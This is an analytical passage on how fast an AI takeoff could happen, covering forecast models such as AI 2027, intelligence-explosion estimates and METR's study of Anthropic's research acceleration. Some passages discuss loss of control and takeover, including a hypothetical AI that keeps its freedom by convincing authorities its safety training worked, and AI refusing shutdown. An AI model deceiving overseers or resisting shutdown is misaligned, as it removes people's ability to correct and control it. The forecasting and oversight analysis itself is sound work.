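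Kokotajlo thinks the loss of control will probably come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but might be worth the money to a political faction. Governments might keep their best AI secret from each other and never sell it. Conquest can also be quicker than building factories. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. Kokotajlo adds that by 1700 Europeans already ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

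Replies to Kokotajlo's essay weakened the historical argument. One objector calculated that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, a rate that would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. The usual estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and loss of control.

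The rest of his argument doesn't depend on 1700. He describes a future in which AI improves gradually and alarms everyone for years, but products take so long to spread that growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. In another, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It outwits the people who might have restrained it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output then takes four years to double. Christiano's criterion classifies the first takeoff as fast and the second as slow, when it should do the reverse.

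When Christiano and Kokotajlo discussed it, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. By Kokotajlo's account, he argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is plausible for software but much less plausible for anything that needs a new factory.

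GDP has other advantages. Davidson notes that it correlates with military power, technological progress and overall productive capacity. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, so a large acceleration with no other obvious cause would be good evidence of AI's impact. The people who compile GDP figures also have no stake in arguments about takeoff.

I think Kokotajlo is right that GDP is a poor warning sign for loss of control, which was the question he asked. GDP is still the right measure for someone who wants to know about output itself, such as a finance ministry. It is also better for timing a takeoff than his proposed replacement. He would call a takeoff slower to the extent that it brings small failures to learn from, widespread alarm, varied AI systems spread over many projects, and a world already in upheaval. He admits that this has no precise resolution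 criteria, so nobody could use it to determine when a takeoff has ended.

### Why ability and impact separate

Regulation can lengthen or shorten the economic takeoff. If AI's abilities rise quickly but governments bar it from medicine, transport and finance, then lift the restrictions over several decades, the economy changes slowly after a fast takeoff in ability. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic impact near zero until an AI nobody controls takes over by force and everything changes at once.

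Adoption delays have a similar effect even without laws. Suppose useful AI arrives in 2027 but takes five years to spread, while superhuman AI arrives in 2032 and spreads in six months. Useful AI then affects the economy in 2032 and superhuman AI does so half a year later, so takeoff lasts six months measured by economic impact but five years measured by ability.

New technology can slow growth at first. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms had to reorganise at great expense before they gained much, and the early effect may have been to reduce output. If AI repeats this, the first economic sign of takeoff could be a fall in output.

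Physical limits hold output back too. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited thinking work raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same. The arithmetic of price indices shows why. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the same basket costs 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its old price, so the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same spending buys 2 times as much, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely shows up in the statistics.

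Official output figures also arrive late. The six weeks from 10 March to 21 April fall in two quarters, and the first official American estimate for the second normally comes out in late July. Growth at 20% a year for six weeks would raise output by about 2.1%, compared with 0.3% at the usual 3%. Statisticians would average that difference over two quarters and later revise it. Output is therefore unsuitable as the end condition for a six-week claim, though it works well for a ten-year claim.

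### The point of no return

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he doubts that the loss will happen in a single day. It could come with an open attack, when someone deploys a dangerous model or finishes training it, or years earlier if weaker AI has already wrecked people's ability to respond. In November 2020 he gave it about a 50% chance by 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

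The point of no return is a more important end condition for decision-makers than superintelligence, because a treaty or a shutdown order is useful only while it can still change the outcome. If superintelligence takes six weeks and the point of no return comes on day 10, governments have ten days to act.

The point of irreversibility is hard to use as an end condition because it depends on what would have happened if people had tried to change course, and they may never try. The problem is worse in Kokotajlo's quieter scenarios, where an AI that wants to keep its freedom needn't fight anybody if it can persuade the authorities that its safety training worked and that the critics are paranoid. Plenty of respected people might be saying so anyway. The day on which the situation became irreversible would look like any other, and even the clairvoyant couldn't identify it without knowing which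 hypothetical rescue attempts count.

An exchange in November 2026 shows how loosely even specialists talk about losing control to AI. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the responses. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, raised the possibility that we had already lost control three months earlier, and wondered whether people meant something concrete, such as AI preventing humans from shutting it down. Roon, who works at OpenAI, found the phrase confusing because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others use it for something milder, like a gradual loss of influence.

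The length of the timeline would differ greatly between these readings. A refused shutdown happens at a specific time, as long as somebody attempts the shutdown. Gradual loss of influence may have no date at all, and people could argue that it began when the first company let AI write most of its code. Extinction is unmistakable, but it has the same drawback as Yudkowsky's bet. Lifland's sentence alone isn't enough to answer Janus's question about three months ago, though the question sounds like a joke.

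Mowshowitz agrees that the loss of control will probably be gradual, but says we can still usefully speak of a point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That seems right for planning, where a rough guess at the last safe moment is better than none, but a forecast that somebody has to score needs a substitute. One option is a shutdown drill, in which a government orders a company to stop a named model everywhere, and control has failed if copies are still running a day later. A failed drill would be strong evidence that control has been lost, but a successful one would be weak evidence of control, since a country may be able to switch off its AI for a day but not live without it for a year.

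### An end for the six-week claim

The 2010 commenter was talking about ability, so the claim needs an end condition that evaluators can check in the model itself. ASI is closest to what he seems to have meant, but "twice the gap" depends on an imaginary median and a disputed scale. Evaluators could avoid both by counting the model's wins against the best humans.

Before the clock starts, an outside evaluator could choose 20 fields of cognitive work in which the best human results leave plenty of room for improvement. Leading human teams would complete 100 tasks in each field, and judges who don't know which work is whose would compare their results with the AI's. The clock would stop on the first day a leading company uses a model that wins at least 95% of the comparisons in 19 of the 20 fields. In chess, a machine that won 95% of its games against the best human player would be rated about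 510 points higher, at roughly 3360.

Relying on judges is a weakness, because people may not recognise work far better than their own. Evaluators should therefore favour tasks with results that anyone can check, such as programs that have to run, proofs that a computer can verify and predictions with clear outcomes. Some of those checks will take longer than six weeks, but evaluators can run them later on saved models, as they would for the start condition.

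## Setting the stages in between and adding up their durations

A takeoff that starts on 10 March and ends on 21 April has 42 days for everything in between. To estimate how long a takeoff will take, forecasters usually divide it into stages, guess how long people would need for each stage without AI, and then work out how much AI will speed each one up. The best-known forecast of this kind came out in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

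### The AI 2027 method

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, a leading company has one in March 2027. The company then builds a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), then a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher, and finally superintelligence.

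For each gap they estimated the human-only time, which is how long the company's researchers would take to cross it without AI help or more chips. They also gave each milestone a speed-up factor. A factor of 5 means a company with that AI improves its methods five times as fast as it would with people alone.

| Milestone | Speed-up factor | Human-only time to the next | Calendar time to the next | Median date |
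|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

Without AI, people would need 118 years to cross all three gaps, but with its help the median time is 13 months. The gap that would take people the longest takes the least calendar time, because by then research is running hundreds of times as fast.

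Lifland explained the basic calculation in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If people would need three years to cross the gap between two stages without AI, and AI makes the work five times as fast, crossing it takes three fifths of a year. The three-year estimate already allows for research getting harder as the easier ideas run out, because the people in the comparison start from the same point as the AI.

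Dividing by the starting factor alone overstates the duration, since AI keeps improving on the way. Let p be the share of the gap that the company has crossed, from 0 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speed-up factor rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂:

m(p) = m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^p

If people need H years for the whole gap, they need H dp for a small share dp of it, and the company with AI needs H dp / m(p). Adding up all the small shares gives the duration:

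T = ∫ H dp / m(p), taken from 0 to 1, = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the gap after SAR, the formula gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 = 0.30 years. For the last gap, it gives 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8 = 0.16 years. Both match the medians in the table, which come from a simulation that drew the human-only times at random thousands of times. For the first gap, the formula gives 0.40 years but the simulated median is 0.3, because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

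### Getting down to six weeks

Suppose that people would need ten years to cross a gap and that the speed-up factor rises from 5 to 50 on the way. The duration is 10 × (0.2 − 0.02) / ln 10 = 0.78 years, or about 9.4 months. To bring that down to six weeks, a forecaster has to make it 6.8 times as short, and could do so by changing any one of these:

- The human-only time could be a year and a half instead of ten years.
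- Both factors could be 6.8 times as high, rising from 34 to 340.
- The starting factor could stay at 5 while the final one rises to about 180 million.

The last figure is absurd because a higher final factor barely speeds up the early part of the work, which takes most of the time. In the original example, the first half of the progress takes 7.1 of the 9.4 months. Even a company that ran at a factor of 50 from the first day would need ten weeks. So a forecaster who expects six weeks should be able to explain why research will already be running very fast when the six weeks begin.

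Another problem is that the medians for the stages can add up to less than the median for the whole takeoff. The three medians in the AI 2027 forecast add up to 0.76 years, or about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months. This happens because a stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early. If three independent stages are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 months, each has a median of 2 months, and the medians add up to 6. But there is a 70% chance that at least one stage takes 12 months, and the median total is 15 months. If a forecaster's medians for the stages add up to six weeks, the takeoff will probably last longer than that.

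The AI 2027 forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Even this is too narrow, because the simulation varied only the human-only times and treated the speed-up factors as certain.

### Where the inputs came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 5 by listing ways in which fast, cheap coding would help. They assumed coding would become about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. A company could use all its chips for its most important project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2). With a few smaller adjustments, the product of these gains was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

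The same approach gave 417 for a SAR, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, both based on surveys, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. In one of these, they imagined speeding up every researcher 30 times. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth as many chips per hour of thought. They estimated that this would reduce progress per hour of thought to 22% of its usual rate, for a net speedup of about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, but the error hardly matters.) They then adjusted for having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best one but prone to the same blind spots.

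The rise from 25 to 250 depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. For taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so the factor rises by 3.25², or about 10. If the median answer had been 2, the factor would have risen only to 100. With the final eightfold rise unchanged, the time from SAR to superintelligence would then have been 9.7 months instead of 5.5.

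The human-only time of 19 years is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have put in ten years of research, at the 2025 level of effort, by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. People would need five more years to get from there to SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so they multiplied by 1.5 twice more: 15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years. But they also gave an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years for the five-year step. If that step takes one year, the next gap takes people 2.3 years, and if it takes 25, the next gap takes them nearly 400. Putting those two times into the duration formula gives two weeks and six years.

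In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably its biggest weakness, because it's hard even to know how to ask people about them. The project estimated that the first two gaps would take 0.3 years each. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom the project had asked for a second opinion, expected them to take 0.55 years and one year.

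Another common objection is that the speed-up factors are too large. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else (Amdahl's law). Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the law applies to doing the same work faster, whereas an AI with better taste would do different work. If its experiments are ten times as informative, the company makes ten times as much progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. This is a good answer, but it depends on taste continuing to improve far beyond the human range, and a survey about differences between people is weak evidence for that.

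### Research taste and limited chips

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which doesn't use human-only times. It simulates AI research from the early 2010s onwards, with each improvement in AI feeding into the next. AI can help by coding experiments and by using research taste to choose and interpret them. A company can run only as many experiments as its chips allow, so more coding helps less and less. Lifland recalled on the podcast that even unlimited coding would make research only about 15 times as fast at today's level of taste. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so the project expects it to drive any very fast takeoff.

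Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on two numbers, M and β. When software becomes ten times as efficient, AI's taste improves enough to multiply research effort by 10^M. But ideas also get harder to find, so making software ten times as efficient requires multiplying the total amount of research ever done by 10^β. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β.

The two numbers also determine how quickly it accelerates. To double the research effort, the accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/M). The next doubling requires 2^(β/M) times as much research as the last, but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes b times as long as the one before:

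b = 2^(β/M) / 2 = 2^(β/M − 1)

With Lifland's median settings, β/M is 0.315/0.248 and b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 forecast, b was about 0.7. Suppose the first doubling takes two weeks and a takeoff needs six doublings, slightly fewer than the rise from 25 to 2,000 required in the AI 2027 forecast. The takeoff lasts 5.9 weeks if b is 0.7, 12 weeks if it is 1, and 20 weeks if it is 1.2.

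About 38% of the model's simulations had b below 1, and 17% had b below 0.7. These figures leave out growth in the company's supply of chips and further improvements in coding. The full model includes both, so its takeoffs are faster than you would predict from b alone.

Lifland published the model's results for the time from Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence, along with his own estimates after considering what the model left out:

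| AC to superintelligence in | Model | Lifland's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the three-year figure so much mainly because the model leaves out AI designing better chips, building factories and automating the rest of the economy, all of which might matter within three years. None of them would matter much within six weeks. By his estimates, the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in six weeks is at most 30%, and presumably far lower. In the fastest simulations the project describes, getting from SAR to superintelligence takes months, and SAR comes after AC. The August 2026 revision made very fast takeoffs even less likely.

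Kokotajlo called the model the best of its kind but trusted it less for takeoff speeds than for dates. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than new measurements were likely to. The project also describes the model's link between skill at AI research and skill at everything else as very rough, so a forecast for superintelligence is less reliable than one for SAR.

The project had found mistakes in its earlier companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast had assumed that if AI doubled researchers' productivity, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland gave an extreme counterexample. An AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve almost nothing if software were already close to perfect, because few improvements would be left to find. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help before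 full automation. Correcting its treatment of that help accounted for about two years of a five-year delay in the predicted arrival.

### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the new model was too complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* points out that the new model has 33 parameters, and that the setting for how the time horizon grows can still move the date of AC by about two decades. When AXRP's host raised a similar worry about the older forecast, Lifland agreed that people with different intuitions could get very different dates. He thought this was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend they could agree how to extrapolate.

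Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. AI automates a growing share f of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effective amount of labour by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, effective labour rises a hundredfold, but research output rises much less because it also depends on chips. If labour has an exponent of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, output is multiplied by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. This is a tenth of the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for a SAR. Most of the difference comes from chips and from taste, which Kwa doesn't model separately.

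Kwa's median date for 99% automation was mid-2032, and he found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions held up fairly well in a simpler model. That is reassuring about dates but is little help in judging a six-week takeoff, because Kwa deliberately left out full automation and superhuman taste, and says his model covers only the period before takeoff from SAR begins.

### Forethought's estimates

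Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, begins after AI can do all AI research and asks how far it could improve without more chips. A toy example shows how progress could either slow down or speed up. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the company can run two AIs on the same chips. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them. The one after that needs 18 papers and takes four AIs four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. If that pattern continued forever, the number of AIs would reach infinity after eight months.

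Eth and Davidson summarise this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1. In the AI Futures Model, M/β plays the same role.

If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even when r is 3, only one doubling finishes within six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes 81 days. The series would fit into six weeks if the first doubling took about 15 days.

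Estimates of r start from data but rely heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, began with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the company would have no extra chips for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by working at ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because some of the remaining ideas would be gone by the time AI took over. Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6. Leaving out any one of the three cuts would have made acceleration look considerably more likely.

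Davidson and Houlden also expected progress to accelerate less than in the toy example, because additional AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the same chips. They estimated that twice as many researchers working in parallel would increase the pace of progress by only about 23%. With r at 3, each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, instead of 63%.

They simulated what would happen after a company automated all its AI research, assuming that it started with a speed-up of between 2 and 32 and that nobody paused to check the results:

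| Amount of progress | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The four-month column gives a rough estimate for six weeks. Three periods of six weeks cover slightly more than four months, so if AI makes three years of progress in four months, it must make at least one year of progress in one of those periods. Davidson and Houlden's figures therefore imply at least a 40% chance that AI will make a year of progress in some six-week period once it has automated AI research. That is surprisingly high, though a year of progress is the weakest version of the six-week claim. The same reasoning gives at least a 10% chance of 3.3 years of progress. But these estimates apply to any six weeks during the explosion, while the claim is about the first six. Davidson and Houlden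 also define a year of progress by the pace from 2020 to 2024, when AI was improving more slowly than it has since.

The largest uncertainty is how much room software has left to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assumed that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. Replying to comments on LessWrong, one of them accepted that the range should be much wider, with a higher probability of really dramatic explosions. Erdil and Barnett, who expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work rather than research, think r is near or below 1 once we count the need for chips and data. They expect an explosion to end before software becomes ten times as efficient.

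Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that efficiency measurements miss abilities that older methods could never have reached with any amount of computation. They suggested that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs. They are probably right that the measurements miss something, but nobody knows how much. Their value for r was 4, while Davidson's most recent estimate was 1.2. Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median.

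### How many generations fit into six weeks?

All these calculations assume that AI improves continuously and uses each improvement immediately. But a company has to finish building a new model before that model can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. It includes designing the new model, running experiments, training it and putting it to work.

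Some loops are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, while improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model doesn't change.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If we use that as the measure of progress, we can calculate how much each generation has to contribute:

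| Shortest generation time | Generations completed in 42 days | Gain needed from each for one year of progress | Gain needed from each for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 | – | – |
| 30 days | 1 | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| 14 days | 3 | 2.2 times | 2,200 times |
| 7 days | 6 | 1.5 times | 46 times |
| 1 day | 42 | 1.06 times | 1.7 times |

With a generation time of two months, no model designed by the starting AI will be ready within the six weeks. Another model may finish training in that time, but people and weaker AIs will have done most of the work on it. One year of progress looks possible with a generation time of a week or two. Ten years of progress would need either a generation time of about a day or far bigger improvements between models than AI companies have ever made.

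Doubling time, the usual measure of fast growth, hides how long each generation takes. An AI that improves 2,200-fold every two weeks has a doubling time of about 30 hours, which suggests daily improvement, but its successor still takes two weeks to arrive. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is, though it can still be extremely fast.

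Companies could shorten the loop by training faster. Forethought gives the example of a two-month training run and new methods that make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a threefold gain to finish in 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. It would have a strong reason to do this in an intelligence explosion, because a model that took two months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results barely changed. But they assumed that training time would halve whenever progress doubled in speed, with no minimum. Ord doubts that anyone can keep shortening it like that. Safety testing could also limit how short the loop can get, since METR usually needs at least a week or two for an outside evaluation.

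Ord expects growth to accelerate while companies are shortening the loop, then continue at a steady and much faster exponential rate once they can't shorten it further, and eventually level off. So a company that still needs months to produce a new model on 10 March would first have to use some of its six weeks shortening that time. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would be very useful for judging a six-week claim, and companies could easily supply them.

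### A timetable for the six weeks

Tyler also wanted to know what was supposed to happen in the middle, and the AI 2027 method can give an answer. If the model of 10 March is a SAR, reaching superintelligence takes 5.5 months at the median human-only times and speed-up factors, about four times the claimed six weeks. To finish by 21 April, the company would need speed-up factors of roughly 100, 1,000 and 8,000 at the three milestones, instead of 25, 250 and 2,000. Alternatively, the two human-only times would have to be about 5 and 24 years, instead of 19 and 95.

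Either change leaves the proportions the same, with 65% of the time before the superintelligent AI researcher and 35% after it. The forecaster should therefore expect that researcher after 27 days, on 6 April, and superintelligence 15 days later. If the AI of 6 April is only slightly better at research than the one of 10 March, the forecast is very doubtful. The forecaster can't defend it by saying that most of the progress comes at the end, because the timetable already allows for that.

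If each generation takes two weeks, only one new model can arrive before 6 April and one more before 21 April. According to the forecast, people would need 19 years to make the progress required of the first model and 95 years to make the progress required of the second. Someone who finds that hard to believe can still defend the six weeks by arguing that each generation will take only a day or two, but should say so before 10 March.

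## Whether present measurements could detect a six-week change

A forecast that puts takeoff between 10 March and 21 April can look doubtful by 6 April, but only if someone can tell how much AI has improved since 10 March. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of progress inside an AI company.

### METR's study of Anthropic

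METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR's list of the data, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on training efficiency and computation, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents and about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from these records and didn't test the unreleased models itself.

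METR's main result was that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic document had put the figure at about 1.7, and Mowshowitz writes that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

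Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. This judgement rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in methods, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

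Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

Outside access revealed that Anthropic's publications had played down the acceleration. The public version of the August risk report put it below a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the private version described a higher overall factor as plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

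The study would have been far too slow to warn of a six-week takeoff. It came out 85 days after METR's access began, which is enough time for two such takeoffs in a row.

### A faster pace or a single jump?

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computation used for training. Hiring is a more plausible alternative to AI as the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026.

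Progress may also have jumped once instead of settling at a faster pace. Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in spring 2026, scored much higher than the models before them. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a jump at that point. The data fitted quite well, but only if the slope after the jump was also steeper, at 1.63 times the earlier one. So a jump can explain part of the 1.9 but probably not all of it. The main evidence for a lasting change comes from only a few models, which Anthropic finished after Mythos and did not release.

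Over six weeks, a jump is even easier to mistake for a faster pace. Suppose a company finishes an unusually large training run and its best ECI score rises by 6 points in a week, then stays there for two months. Measuring the six weeks around the jump would give nearly four times the usual pace, while measuring the next six weeks would show no progress, so neither figure is a good guide to what happens next.

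### Why staff report much larger gains

In October, Anthropic staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

There are good reasons to doubt such numbers. METR distrusted the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Respondents may also be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter reading of an earlier claim, under which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and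 when thinking. The essay calls it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

A similar argument uses counts of code. Kwa (2026) calculated in July that if each line of code in Anthropic's eightfold increase in output was worth as much as before, its researchers must be more than twice as productive. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

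But even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't contradict METR's figure of 2, because the two measure different things. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better methods and through larger training runs. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, better methods must supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5 to bring the total from 1 to 2, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.

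That research needs both people and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' productivity, so going three times as fast requires a ninefold gain in productivity. Cotra's range for the gain needed at the start of a doubling is 4 to 9 times. She thinks the gain needed by now is higher, maybe 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster.

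She finds it striking that her estimate is so close to the staff's 12, but the agreement depends heavily on the square root. If productivity had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold pace of discovery would need only a 4.8-fold gain. With the exponent of 0.2 that fits Kwa's forecasting model, it would need a 243-fold gain. Staff polls are therefore useful for noticing that something has changed, but nobody can yet convert them into a pace of progress.

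### How forecasters used the result

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts and assumed that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues had published the project's previous forecasts less than three months earlier. In those forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

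Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now everyone in the group expected one in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They reached these forecasts by several routes:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
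| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree less than they appear to, because several rely on data from the same company and one relies on the staff reports. The earliest date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If a noisy measurement gives a result that had a probability below 4% under a model, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

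They also compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario and concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches a speed-up of 1.7 only in about spring 2027. The five-month lead is as uncertain as the speed-up estimate it is based on. If Anthropic's overall pace was only 1.3 times the old one and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's speed-up was 1.24, and much or all of the lead disappears.

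Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that past observations are noisy and that a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the date. He also thinks people shouldn't have needed METR's report, since the companies had been saying similar things for months. By Mowshowitz's account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, was now warning that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

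Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, since it was already better at research than he had realised and improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after that. A doubling in pace without a severe shortage of chips rules out the strongest claims that chips hold research back, but a shortage could still slow progress later. METR's result is therefore good evidence that a takeoff may start sooner, but much weaker evidence about how long it will last.

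### How long it takes to see a change of pace

Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting different curves to the same scores. The simplest is a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another is a line with a bend, which represents one pace before some date and a different pace after it. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it includes the straight line as a special case, so it is evidence of a change in pace only if the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

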